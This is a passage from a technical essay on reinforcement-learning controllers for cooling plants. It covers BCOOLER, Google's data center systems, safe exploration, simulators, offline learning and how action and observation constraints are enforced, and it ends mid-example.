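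The controller scores one action and leaves the following ones to whatever policy the training data reflects. Its networks predict an average and a set of extremes over 15 minutes, but not the full state at the end, so the controller can't feed one prediction into the next to compare sequences of actions. It therefore isn't model-predictive control as Lazic and colleagues define it.

### The dispute over Google's data centers

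Rawat surveys commercial uses of reinforcement learning and tries to separate real deployments from claims about them. The survey counts BCOOLER as a confirmed case, but counts Google's data centers only if a public primary source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning "rather than predictive control". *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) similarly places networks that predict PUE, and the later tuning of cooling setpoints by very large operators, under predictive modelling, and discusses deep reinforcement learning separately.

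Rawat's caution makes sense for the 2016 and 2018 announcements, which describe prediction and selection but never use the term "reinforcement learning". But the 2022 paper is a public primary source, and more than half of its authors worked at DeepMind or Google. It calls BCOOLER's method a "core RL algorithm" and says it is similar to the one controlling the cooling in Google's data centers, citing Gamble and Gao. Elsewhere it says that BCOOLER was based on the data center work. Rawat's own summary describes BCOOLER as building on "earlier reinforcement learning" for Google's data centers, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal to count them.

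However, "similar" is vague. Luo and colleagues list the core steps as learning an ensemble, discarding actions that break limits, and choosing among the rest by balancing exploration against exploitation. They present their changes as additions to this core: features chosen by experts, rules that help enforce the limits, and a more efficient search. The natural reading is that the data center system shared all the core steps, including exploration. But they do not confirm this for each step, and neither Gamble nor Gao co-wrote the paper. The two accounts can be compared on only one detail, the treatment of low-confidence actions, and they differ on it.

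The 2022 paper probably meets Rawat's standard for calling the 2018 system reinforcement learning, since people at the companies that built the system identified its method that way, and Google's statements at the time are consistent with that. The paper doesn't justify assuming that BCOOLER's other details, such as its exploration rate, retraining schedule or 15-minute horizon, also applied in Google's data centers. The demand for reinforcement learning "rather than predictive control" may be impossible to settle cleanly, since both the 2018 system and BCOOLER choose actions by comparing predictions.

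### Looking fifteen minutes ahead

BCOOLER's planning horizon is a better guide to what it can do than the name of its method. Each decision accounts for three five-minute steps, and later effects don't change the score.

An action might raise the plant's power by 20 kW for the first 15 minutes and lower it by 20 kW for the following hour. It would use an extra 5 kWh and then save 20 kWh. The networks learn only about the first 15 minutes, so they correctly predict an extra 20 kW, and the exploiting rule chooses to do nothing instead. The controller may still try the action occasionally while exploring. The sensors will record the saving, but only after the period that the software uses to evaluate the action, so more data will only reinforce the prediction of an extra 20 kW.

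Daily retraining does not extend the controller's horizon, because BCOOLER's training targets cover only 15 minutes in every round. Policy iteration, a standard way to find policies that do well over long periods, could extend it with temporal-difference targets. Each step's estimate would then include the estimate for the next step, so a saving an hour away would affect estimates five minutes earlier with each round of updates. Retraining improves BCOOLER's predictions and changes which policy supplies the next two actions, but the controller still minimizes the same 15-minute average.

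Even that change of policy affects the predictions slowly, because the networks train on all the data collected so far. After a month, the latest day supplies only about 3 percent of the examples, so the predicted 15 minutes reflect a mixture of all the policies that have run the plant, with only a small contribution from today's.

Some decisions required looking further ahead than the networks did, so Luo and colleagues did not leave those to the networks. A chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the decision to turn one off depended on whether the others could carry the load for the next two hours. Two hours is 24 steps, and the networks' predictions covered only three. The team used expert knowledge and past data to write rules for how many chillers to run, and left the remaining settings to the learned controller. The order in which the chillers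 took turns had consequences over weeks, because each machine had to do its share of the running, and the team left that decision out of the experiment.

Simply lengthening the horizon to two hours would have made it hard to detect the effect of the one action that the network scores, because average power over two hours depends on 24 successive actions as well as on the weather and the building's load. This problem with Monte Carlo targets gets worse as the horizon grows. Most of the other settings also didn't need a longer horizon. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, and Luo and colleagues judged that the actions left to the networks needed planning only 5 to 15 minutes ahead.

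One argument for using reinforcement learning in cooling was that actions can have long-term effects. Rawat similarly considers the method appropriate only when present actions alter later states and rewards are delayed, as they do in cooling plants. In BCOOLER, however, hand-written rules handled the longest-lasting effects that the system dealt with, and the learned part handled effects that were mostly over within 15 minutes. Its energy savings at the two sites must have come largely from balancing the machines better under current conditions. Methods that plan over hours might achieve savings that BCOOLER could not.

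A short horizon also affects safety, because the 24 predicted readings cover the same 15 minutes. A setting that would push a temperature over its limit after 25 minutes passes the filter. The controller chooses again every five minutes, so later predictions will normally show the problem while a different setting can still prevent it. That works for water flow, which responds quickly, but less well for anything that warms slowly and takes just as long to cool.

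The controller in Google's data centers may have predicted further ahead than BCOOLER did. Gamble and Gao do not say how far ahead the 2018 system predicted, but the predictions used for checks in 2016 extended four times as far as those of BCOOLER's networks. Demand for cooling is also steadier in a data center, which would make longer-range predictions more reliable.

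## Learning and testing on a plant that cannot stop

BCOOLER's networks had to learn the effects of different settings from plants that were cooling occupied buildings, so nobody could run a plant badly for a week to see what happened. Luo and colleagues also had no accurate simulator. They had to rely on less than a year of records from when the ordinary rules ran the plant, and on the records BCOOLER produced once it took over. BCOOLER produced only about 300 samples a day, or roughly 6,000 in three weeks, and the building managers expected it to match the ordinary rules within a few weeks.

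### Why records of normal operation teach a controller little

The older records were far more plentiful but held little information about what different settings do, because the rules responded to the same conditions in the same way every time and many settings never changed.

A hypothetical plant uses 0.5 kW for each ton of cooling load and 20 kW for each pump. Its rules require one pump for every 400 tons, so it never runs just one pump at 800 tons. The three models below all fit the plant's records perfectly, but they make different predictions for that case.

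| Model | kW per ton | kW per pump | 400 tons, 1 pump | 800 tons, 2 pumps | 800 tons, 1 pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 20 | 220 kW | 440 kW | 420 kW |
| Ignores the pumps | 0.55 | 0 | 220 kW | 440 kW | 440 kW |
| Exaggerates the pumps | 0.4 | 60 | 220 kW | 440 kW | 380 kW |

If a is the power per ton and b is the power per pump, every model with a + b/400 = 0.55 fits the records. Another ten years of records collected under the same rules would not narrow the choice, because the load and the number of pumps would still rise together.

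Luo and colleagues encountered the second kind of model. When they changed the settings in the input, the predictions often stayed the same, because the networks were relying on the sensor readings alone. The error on recorded data was still low, so the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal the problem. But a controller that ranks 100,000 candidates by such predictions is choosing almost at random. BCOOLER's ensemble might not reveal the problem either, since ten networks that all ignore the settings can still make similar predictions.

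### Getting the networks to use the settings

To detect the problem, the team adapted unit tests from software engineering, which are small checks with known right answers. With help from cooling engineers, they listed a few dozen relationships, such as the energy wasted by running too many chillers at low load, and confirmed each one in historical data from similar conditions. In each test, the team takes one recorded moment, changes a single setting and compares the predicted effect with the expected one. One such change is raising or lowering the chillers' setpoint by half a degree from 42°F.

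There were soon too many tests to inspect by eye, so the team combined them into a score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / norm

The norm puts different relationships on a common scale, and a lower score is better. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

Each test changes only one setting, while the controller may change several at once. The tests also cover only relationships the engineers already understood, so a network that had correctly learned something surprising could score worse than one that had learned the conventional view.

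The first remedy was to give the networks fewer inputs. The plant had 176 measurements, and with that many a network can often predict power well without using the settings. Luo and colleagues started with the settings that directly affect each prediction and added a handful of important readings. They left out readings known to be strong confounders, which vary along with a setting and can lead a network to attribute the setting's effect to them. They kept 50 measurements in all and chose them separately for different groups of predictions, because water flow depends on a few things and energy use on almost every setting. This sometimes raised the ordinary prediction error, which they accepted in exchange for better predictions of the effects of actions.

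Even then the networks could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although those pumps draw a lot of power. The team solved this by dropping the records from when the rules controlled the plant and training only on data from when BCOOLER was in control, which included its deliberate exploration. They discarded about ten times as much data as they kept. They suspected that settings and conditions were so closely tied together in the older records that no network could separate their effects, as with the pumps in the invented plant.

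Nobody knows how much each remedy helped. To find out, the team would have had to run two versions of the controller long enough to cover a range of weather, while the plants themselves were changing. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and minerals build up and regain it when cleaned. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when someone recalibrates them. The better unit-test scores show that the networks responded more sensibly to the settings, but nobody measured how much energy that saved.

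### Three kinds of training data on a Google server floor

Four years earlier, Lazic and colleagues at Google had compared kinds of training data on live equipment. They built a controller for the air handling units on a server floor, separate from the system that ran the cooling plants. It set each unit's fan speed and water valve to regulate cold-aisle temperature and the difference in air pressure between the hot and cold aisles.

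Their model is much simpler than a neural network. It predicts the next sensor readings as a weighted sum of recent ones:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1]

Here x stands for the temperatures and pressures, u for the fan and valve settings, and d for the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water, which the controller cannot change. A, B and C are tables of weights. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses data from the past two and a half minutes. A linear model can approximate how air and heat behave over a narrow range of conditions, although their behavior is not linear.

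With many dozens of units on the floor, the model's tables of weights could have been very large. Lazic and colleagues let each reading depend only on nearby equipment, at most the ten closest units for pressure and the six closest for cold-aisle temperature. They also used the same weights wherever the layout repeated, so a single experiment provided data on each weight from many places at once.

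The model began by predicting that nothing would ever change. To improve it, the team moved every fan and valve in a random walk:

u[t+1] = u[t] + v, kept between u_min and u_max

At each step the software draws a change v at random between −Δ and Δ. The range from u_min to u_max came from historical data. Where no such data exists, the researchers suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually. The limit Δ on each change protects the equipment, because large changes may wear it out over time.

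They then trained three versions of the model on different data:

- three hours of the random walk;
- a week of records from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data;
- three hours of data from a controller that always took the action its current model rated best, within the same kind of safe range but with no exploratory actions.

Each version controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. The table gives the average cost of fan power and water, in the controller's own units, when temperature and pressure were close to target. Low load means up to 70 percent of the maximum, and cool water means up to 20.5°C.

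| Training data | Low load, cool water | Low load, warm water | High load, cool water | High load, warm water | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 3 hours | 84.3 | 85.8 | 142.4 | 144.6 | 110.2 |
| PID records, 1 week | 94.4 | 93.8 | 149.4 | 148.9 | 117.9 |
| No exploration, 3 hours | 99.6 | 112.7 | 178.2 | 182.1 | 140.4 |

The random walk produced the cheapest controller under all four conditions. The controller trained on the week of PID records cost about 7 percent more overall, which is better than BCOOLER's experience might suggest, but it strayed from its targets more often. The old PID controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water. A model trained on their records may learn that offset instead of the effects of the fans and valves.

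The third dataset covered a wider range of settings than the PID records, yet it produced the most expensive controller. The controller that collected this data chose settings based on its current model's predictions, and a controller that learns this way can settle on a wrong model and keep acting on it. Data from a learning controller is therefore not automatically better than data from fixed rules, and BCOOLER's occasional exploration may have been essential to the value of its records. A reviewer of the paper by Lazic and colleagues objected that the incoming water was somewhat warmer on the day the third controller was tested. Sorting the results by water temperature removes part of that difference, and the third controller still did worst in every column.

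*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) similarly reports that, in scheduling problems, broad random data can train a better policy than data from good hand-written rules. The claim covers only cases where lack of variety is the main obstacle. The random schedules came from an offline model, and the paper advises against random actions in live production.

### The comparison with the existing controllers

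Lazic and colleagues also ran the random-walk version for a day with the same kind of target as the PID controllers and compared it with a week of PID control. The random-walk version cost 94 percent as much to run. A version that controlled cold-aisle temperature directly cost 90.7 percent as much, so the paper estimates that the method could save about 9 percent of the floor's cooling costs. Part of that potential saving comes from running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures rather than from better coordination.

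The new controller's advantage depended on server load and water temperature. At low load with cool water it did worse than the old one, with a cost of 106.4 against 95.3 in its own units. At low load with warm water the two were nearly equal. At high load the new controller's cost was much lower, at 130.5 against 170.3 with cool water and 128.7 against 187.8 with warm water. It might therefore save nothing on a floor that is usually lightly loaded in a cool climate.

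Measured by the controller's cost formula, the overall saving is 18 percent, three times the 6 percent saving in money. The formula squares each setting's distance from its minimum, so it exaggerates how much running equipment hard adds to real bills.

The test was also short, one day against one week, and the comparison uses only the roughly 74 percent of the data in which both controllers were close to their targets. Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure needs longer experiments. They also note that a controller in long service might have to explore again as equipment drifts or rare conditions arise, which they did not study. The gain in setup time is easier to accept. Exploration took a few hours, whereas engineers typically need weeks to configure the cooling of a new floor.

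### What makes exploration safe

Lazic and colleagues call their exploration safe without defining the word. The usual formal definition comes from Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). They begin by observing that most theories of exploration assume a learner can get from any state to any other, which means it can eventually recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for most physical systems; a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to where it started.

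Their definition needs a home state s₀, a moment T at which someone calls off the exploration, and a probability δ. An exploring policy is δ-safe if there is some return policy for which

E[ P(reach s₀ from S_T) ] ≥ δ

where S_T is the state at time T. The average E covers both the places the exploration might have led and every version of the system that the evidence still allows. One return policy has to serve for all of these versions. Suppose there are two possible routes home, only one of them works, and nobody knows which. A route exists in either case, but any single plan fails half the time.

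Safety can depend on how often an action occurs, so a list of safe states and actions is not enough. Starting a chiller every ten minutes wears it out, for instance, even though a single start does no harm.

A server room that reached 50°C and then cooled down again would satisfy the definition, because it was able to return, but the heat might still ruin the servers. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires every step to be safe and to leave a safe way back. In its test with a simulated rover beside a crater, a version that didn't require a safe way back soon reached a spot with no safe path onward.

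On the server floor, home is ordinary operation with temperatures inside their limits, and the return policy is to hand the fans and valves back to the PID controllers. Three features of the floor make it likely that this works:

- **Known ranges.** Each fan and valve stays within values that historical data suggests are safe. This applies to each one separately, though. Every fan near a rack could reach its minimum at the same time, a combination that the records may never have contained. Independent random walks make that unlikely to last, but they do not rule it out.
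- **Slow temperatures.** The air along the racks takes longer to respond than the fans and valves do. A bad setting that lasts 30 seconds has little effect, and a sensor can show the temperature rising before it reaches the limit. The same slowness delays recovery, so the return has to begin early.
- **Reversible actions.** A fan can speed up again within moments. A chiller is different: under the two-hour limit on switching at BCOOLER's plants, a controller that turned one off as an experiment might not be able to undo it in time.

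None of this yields a number for δ, so there is no calculated probability of return. A reviewer asked whether the team only limited the size of each step during exploration or also monitored temperatures at critical points. The published paper describes limits on range and step size but no such monitoring. Exploration on the data center floor was probably safe, but the case for that rests on engineering judgment and a few hours without reported trouble.

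### Simulators and their errors

A controller can try settings in a simulator that would be dangerous on a real plant. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives this as the reason for training its controller in a physics simulator. Another reason, which Chervonyi and colleagues draw from DeepMind's live work, is that plant owners have a say in how much the controller explores and often want it to start saving energy sooner.

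Their simulator is "semi-analytical" because it combines equations for the chillers, towers and pumps with commercial software that simulates water flowing through pipes. The equation for the water leaving a cooling tower shows why physics is useful here:

T_out = T_in − (T_in − T_wb)(1 − e^(−k))

T_in is the temperature of the water entering the tower, T_wb is the wet-bulb temperature, and k depends on pump and fan speeds through constants fitted to plant data. Because e^(−k) stays above zero at any fan speed, the simulated water never gets colder than the wet-bulb temperature. A neural network trained only on records could predict colder water than that at fan speeds missing from those records.

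Chervonyi and colleagues compared the simulator with data from a large commercial plant. The simulated chiller's power rose and fell with the real one's, but they had to tune the constants for a precise match. The simulator also reproduced the point at which two chillers become more efficient than one. That is better evidence than a good match to past power readings because it checks the response to an action, which is also why BCOOLER needed unit tests.

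The simulator takes about 10 seconds to compute five minutes of plant time. One copy therefore produces 8,640 five-minute steps a day, 30 times as many as a real plant, but would need almost four months to produce a million. Chervonyi and colleagues tried four small tasks, such as choosing how many chillers to run, and only one of three standard learning algorithms found the best policy on all of them. They did not transfer any policy to a real plant, and they describe their checks on the simulator as incomplete.

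Optimization makes a simulator's errors more harmful than their average size suggests. The learner searches for settings with low simulated energy use, so it will find settings where the simulator underestimates energy use as well as settings that really save energy.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, used a digital twin, a simulator that engineers keep calibrated to one particular plant. On average, its predictions differed from the records by 0.5 percent for the temperature of the returning chilled water, 2.9 percent for the power of the chilled water pumps and 1.9 percent for the cooling plant's total power. The best policy used 4.09 percent less power than conventional rules and never broke the limits on temperature or humidity. But it was tested inside the twin, and the saving is only about twice the average error in total power. Some of the error will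 cancel out, since it affects both policies. A larger concern is that the twin, which was calibrated on historical data, may be least accurate when the chilled water is colder than the rules would make it, and the best policy achieved part of its saving by choosing colder water.

### Learning from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning does without both the simulator and live exploration, and learns a policy entirely from stored records. Its characteristic error arises because the new policy will take actions that the old one did not. Zhang and colleagues write this error as

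ε(π) = E[ Q^π(s, a) − Q̂(s, a) ]

where Q^π is the true action value under the new policy π and Q̂ is the estimate learned from the records. The average runs over the states and actions that π would produce, some of which the records do not contain. The policy favors actions with high estimates, so it tends to pick those whose values are too high. With temporal-difference learning, each overestimate then enters the training targets for earlier steps, and the errors build up.

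Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to two server rooms in a commercial data center in China. They had 15 to 20 months of records, or 140,000 to 180,000 samples per room. Their policy maximizes, in simplified form,

λQ̂(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − symmetry penalty

The first term rewards actions with high estimated value. The second penalizes distance from the action a in the records, which keeps the policy near settings people have already tried. The third penalizes actions for which a model's forward and backward predictions disagree. Physical laws generally also hold with time reversed, so a model that predicts the next state and then runs backward should return to where it began.

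Under the policy, the air-cooling units used 14 to 21 percent less energy per unit of server energy than under PID control. Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. The energy comparison excludes the chillers and towers, although the incoming water temperature and chilled water pump speed stayed steady when the policy took over.

This success seems to contradict Luo and colleagues, since some of the PID controllers' fans had run at almost constant speed for long periods. Zhan and colleagues probably succeeded because their model includes the symmetry penalty and a map of which sensors and cooling units affect one another. Both additions improved the model's predictions in their tests. Lazic and colleagues had also obtained a working controller from PID records, though a more expensive one. Ordinary records seem to be enough for a useful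 controller when engineers supply some of the missing physics, but engineers can't find out whether very different settings would be better if the policy has to stay near the old ones.

Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others, including Lazic and colleagues' controller, on a test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Their method was the most efficient and kept the temperature within its limit, while two of the other learning methods saved energy by letting the cold aisle get too warm. But a rig with one cooling unit is a poor test of Lazic and colleagues' controller, because much of the controller's advantage comes from coordinating many units.

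A policy trained in a simulator or on records must still be tried on the real plant. *LC-Opt* proposes an intermediate step called shadow mode, in which the controller reads live sensors and computes settings that operators log but do not apply. This can expose software faults and strange settings without risk to the plant, but it can't show what effect those settings would have had, because the plant is still responding to the existing controller. *LC-Opt* then proposes supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the system. The operator of Zhan and colleagues' data center was similarly cautious, letting the policy control four of the cooling units in each room, then six, and only later all ten or eleven.

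## Limits on actions and limits on measured outcomes

The operator of Zhan and colleagues' data center limited the risk from a new policy by giving it only a few cooling units at first. A controller that runs a whole plant has to work within explicit limits instead. An action constraint restricts the instruction itself: the setpoint of a certain chiller may not exceed 42°F, for example. An observation constraint restricts a later sensor reading: a certain thermometer may not read above 45°F at any time in the coming period. In slightly simplified form, Luo and colleagues write them as

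action constraint: x ≤ aₜ ≤ y

observation constraint: c(sₜ, …, s_T) ≤ u

Here aₜ is the list of settings at step t, and x and y are the lowest and highest permitted values. The function c selects one number from the sensor readings between step t and the end of the period, such as the highest reading of one thermometer, and u is the limit on that number.

### Why only the instruction can be guaranteed

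Software can check an action constraint before it sends a command, because it already has every number the check needs. In an example from Gao and Gamble's patent application, a facility may run at most 10 cooling towers, and 10 are already running. If the machine learning system proposes settings that would start another, the local controller rejects them. This check works no matter how bad the learned model is, but it protects the plant only if 10 is a sensible limit.

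A temperature limit for the next 15 minutes is harder to enforce because the readings do not exist yet. They depend partly on the settings and partly on the weather, the demand for cooling and the condition of the machines. The simulator that Chervonyi and colleagues built relates the temperature of the water leaving a chiller to the heat removed:

T_out = T_in − Q/C

Suppose a chiller can remove at most 1,000 tons of heat, and cooling the water flow by 1°F takes 100 tons. Water that returns at 54°F can leave at 44°F. If demand rises and the water returns at 56°F, the coldest it can leave is 46°F, even though the setpoint is still 44°F. The setpoint is within its limits, but the water is 1°F above a 45°F limit on its measured temperature. Starting a second chiller could have prevented this, but only if the controller had predicted the warmer water in time.

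Luo and colleagues therefore designed BCOOLER to satisfy the observation constraints as long as its predictions were correct. Its filter leaves a margin where the networks' predictions differ, which makes violations less likely, but the filter still depends on those predictions.

The managers of the two sites tolerated small violations, so the team could in principle have treated these limits as costs and minimized

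energy + λ × (degrees above the limit)

Somebody would then have to choose λ by deciding how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to keep the water from running 1°F too warm for five minutes. If they choose 5 kWh, the controller will let the water run that warm whenever doing so saves more than 5 kWh. The team found it very hard to get anyone to specify such values, and used thresholds instead.

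Later work has not closed this gap. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, penalties in the reward do not guarantee that a model-free controller respects its limits at every step. The review lists three remedies:

- **Projection** replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Zhang and colleagues do this, so a proposed setpoint of 53°F under a maximum of 52°F becomes 52°F. That guarantees the setpoint but not the water temperature, for which they test each candidate policy in their digital twin beforehand.
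- **Lagrangian methods** adjust the penalties during training according to how far the policy breaks its limits. This normally controls an average, and a policy with an acceptable average can still break a limit on a hot afternoon.
- **Control barrier functions** rule out actions that would bring the plant toward a limit too quickly. Working out which actions those are takes a model of how the plant responds.

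Each of these limits either restricts the instructions sent to the plant or depends on a prediction, so a guarantee about temperature is only as reliable as the model that makes the prediction.

How much violation is acceptable depends on what the plant cools. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learned valve controller for buildings that can take over after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40 percent. It automatically gives up control when the measured rate reaches 60 percent. Those rates would be unacceptable for the air intakes of a server hall. Published tolerances are also hard to compare because they use different measures. The 2026 review cites one controller that stayed within 1.2°C of its setpoints and another system that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10 percent. The review argues that a certifiable controller must declare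 its limits and report its violations in the same terms as the guarantee.

### BCOOLER's 83 limits

BCOOLER had to respect 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Luo and colleagues give the permitted range of every setting at one of the two sites:

| Setting | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint of each of three chillers | 40 to 52°F |
| Chillers running with compressors | 0 to 3 |
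| Chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Chilled water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52°F |
| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Condenser water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled water loop | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Chilled water pumps running | 1 to 3 |

These ranges are wide and wouldn't protect the building by themselves. Running zero chillers with compressors makes sense in cold weather, and running zero chillers in free cooling makes sense in hot weather, but doing both at once would leave the building without cooling, so other limits have to exclude such combinations. The lower and upper ends of the twelve ranges account for at most 24 of the 59 action constraints, so most of the constraints must cover something else, such as how settings may be combined.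 Together, the action constraints remove about 99% of coarse combinations before any network makes a prediction.

The team tied each observation constraint to one sensor that the controller's actions could affect. The limit itself could be a formula, and one of them was

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

where t₁ is a measured temperature and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values that managers chose. Luo and colleagues do not explain the formula, but it has the shape of a schedule that makes the limit stricter as another reading rises. Suppose that reading, o₁, is the outdoor temperature, with l₂ = 60°F, h₂ = 80°F, l₁ = 48°F, h₁ = 42°F and h₃ = 50°F. The innermost expression slides from 48°F on a 60°F day to 42°F on an 80°F day. The formula adds 3°F of tolerance and never lets the limit exceed 50°F. The water may then reach 50°F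 when it is 60°F outside, 48°F at 70°F and 45°F at 80°F. A controller has to predict its own water temperature and compare it with a limit that moves with the weather.

### Writing down what the managers knew

A facility manager could tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but the managers had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, in mathematical form. Hand-written rules didn't require such a list because they do only what the person writing them thought of. If the rules always run at least one pump, nobody needs to forbid running none. A program that searches through combinations, however, will consider any that the limits don't exclude.

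The team drew up the list of constraints with Trane and the managers before the live experiments. Some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints, so a correct number could still set the wrong limit. For example, a limit of 45 meant in Fahrenheit would have no effect on a sensor that reports in Celsius.

Some of the limits also contradicted each other, so in some control cycles BCOOLER found no permitted action. Luo and colleagues do not give the conflicting limits, but an invented example shows how individually reasonable limits can conflict. Suppose one limit requires 1,000 gallons of condenser water per minute for each running chiller, another caps each pump at 1,800 gallons per minute, and a third allows only one pump at light load. Two chillers running at light load would need 2,000 gallons per minute from a pump that may deliver only 1,800. In the real cases,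 BCOOLER handed control back to the ordinary rules, and the team traced the conflict and repaired it with Trane.

The team found other faulty limits by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the ordinary rules. Several times, the rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them, and Trane and the team relaxed these limits as well. Averaged over one of the live experiments, BCOOLER met its observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the ordinary rules did. This comparison is more informative than BCOOLER's rate alone because some violations came from badly chosen limits.

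Relaxing a limit because the old rules broke it makes sense if the plant came to no harm. But both ways of finding errors are better at catching limits that are too strict than limits that are missing. People have a reason to investigate when a conflict stops the controller or an over-strict limit wastes energy. A missing limit may even improve the energy figures. It comes to light when the controller does damage that nobody had thought to forbid, or when a person recognizes the danger in an odd decision. The managers' ability to recognize a bad situation was therefore still needed after the list was finished.

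### How many chillers to run

The limit of one switch per chiller every two hours is easy to enforce, because the software only has to check when each machine last switched. But a chiller that stops must then stay off for at least two hours, which makes the temperature limits harder to meet.

Suppose a plant has two chillers of 500 tons each. At 7:00 the building needs 450 tons, and the controller turns one chiller off. Its networks correctly predict that the water will stay cold for the next 15 minutes. By 8:15 the building needs 600 tons. If the limit on switching chillers has no exceptions, the second chiller can't start until 9:00, and the plant is at least 100 tons short for 45 minutes. The water warms past its temperature limit, and no permitted action can prevent it.

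This is why Luo and colleagues left the number of chillers to hand-written rules. The rules do not guarantee the water temperature either. They replace a 15-minute prediction with the engineers' judgment of how many chillers should be safe for two hours, and a conservative rule will sometimes keep a chiller running that the building does not need.

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, uses a learned controller that sets the flow of water through each chiller and thereby decides which ones run. The controller's reward ranks the constraints and penalizes only the highest-ranked one that the plant is breaking. Frequent switching lowers the reward, but the controller can still switch a chiller any number of times if the expected gain is large enough. Software can check a switching limit exactly,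 so using a penalty instead of a hard limit gives up a guarantee for little benefit.

Model-predictive control can plan the switching instead, but the number of possible plans doubles with every step for every chiller. *Real-Time Nonlinear Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control With Horizon-Tail Relaxations* (Nurkanović, 2026) simplifies the later steps of each plan, since the controller carries out only the first step. Early steps must switch whole chillers on or off, while later ones may use fractions of a chiller, which are much easier to compute. The method also does part of the calculation before the latest sensor readings arrive. In a numerical example of data center cooling, it cut the average computing time between measurement and action by 94 percent compared with an established method, and total cost differed by less than 1 percent. The method can include a minimum time between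 switches, but it needs a model of the plant that stays accurate over the whole plan, which Luo and colleagues did not have.

### When the sensor is wrong

Observation constraints apply to a sensor's reading, which may differ from the water's actual temperature. At BCOOLER's plants, a master sensor measured the chilled water supply, and the 45°F limit applied to its reading. Each chiller held its setpoint using a separate sensor at its own outlet.

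Luo and colleagues describe cases where the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor. A chiller set to 45°F then produced water that the master sensor measured at 43°F. This was colder than the limit required, and the compressor used extra power to cool it that far. BCOOLER learned from the plant's records that a setpoint of 47°F would bring the master reading to 45°F, just within the limit.

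BCOOLER could make this correction because its action constraints allowed chiller setpoints up to 52°F. The managers might instead have tried to protect the water temperature by capping the setpoints at 45°F. Software could have guaranteed that cap, but meeting an action constraint doesn't guarantee the outcome it is meant to protect. With the cap in place, the plant would have gone on making 43°F water, and if a chiller's sensor had read 2°F low, the cap would have allowed water at 47°F.

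The reverse case is hypothetical, and Luo and colleagues do not report one like it. Suppose the chiller's sensor is accurate and the master sensor has drifted until it reads 2°F low:

| | Chiller sensor reads 2°F high (reported) | Master sensor reads 2°F low (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller setpoint | 47°F | 47°F |
| Chiller sensor | 47°F | 47°F |
| Master sensor | 45°F | 45°F |
| Actual water temperature | 45°F | 47°F |

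The controller receives the same readings in both cases, so it chooses the same setpoint and earns the same reward. In the hypothetical case, the master reading meets the limit while the water is 2°F too warm. More data from these two sensors would not help the controller tell the cases apart.

When only one chiller is running, the water at its outlet should be at about the same temperature as the water in the common supply pipe, so Luo and colleagues plotted the two readings against each other to check whether the sensors agreed. The plot can show a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong, and even two accurate sensors can differ slightly because they sit in different places. Identifying a faulty sensor requires a third thermometer or a recalibration.

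A drifting master sensor does more harm under an optimizer than under a fixed rule. If the ordinary rules hold every chiller at 43°F by its own sensor, the water stays at 43°F whatever the master sensor reads. BCOOLER was trying to raise the master reading to its limit, because warmer water saves energy. With the reading at that limit, a sensor that read 2°F low would put the water 2°F over it. Slack in operators' settings also protects against errors they don't know about, but an optimizer uses up that slack to save energy.

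Some evidence suggests that sensor drift matters less than this implies. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 zones whose controllers increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. A controller using raw sensor readings and one using the true values made different decisions 2.6 percent of the time with normal drift and 7 percent of the time with eight times as much. Air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. But the drift was random and could push readings either way, and the controllers did not search for settings that would bring a reading right up to its limit. Under normal conditions, even the controller using true values left carbon dioxide above the threshold 41 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent with no control, so this measure could not have shown much harm.

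*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial in which mismatched sensors caused trouble. A learned controller for home heating and cooling based its decisions on the temperature of the air returning to the system, but it could act only by changing the setpoint of a thermostat with its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often switched the system off too early, so energy use fell below the controller's predictions, and the controller kept learning from distorted records. BCOOLER's steady 2°F offset was probably easier to learn than the behavior of a thermostat that rounds its readings and switches only after the temperature has moved some way.

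### Google's narrow operating range

In 2018, Google restored some safety margin by limiting its data center system to a narrower operating range. Limits on settings cannot guarantee temperatures, but they can keep a plant close to conditions in which operators know from experience what temperatures to expect. Gamble and Gao did not publish the range for any setting or estimate the savings Google gave up.

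The cost of a narrow range depends on where the best setting lies. Suppose a plant's power in kilowatts is

P = 500 + 0.5 (T − 65)²

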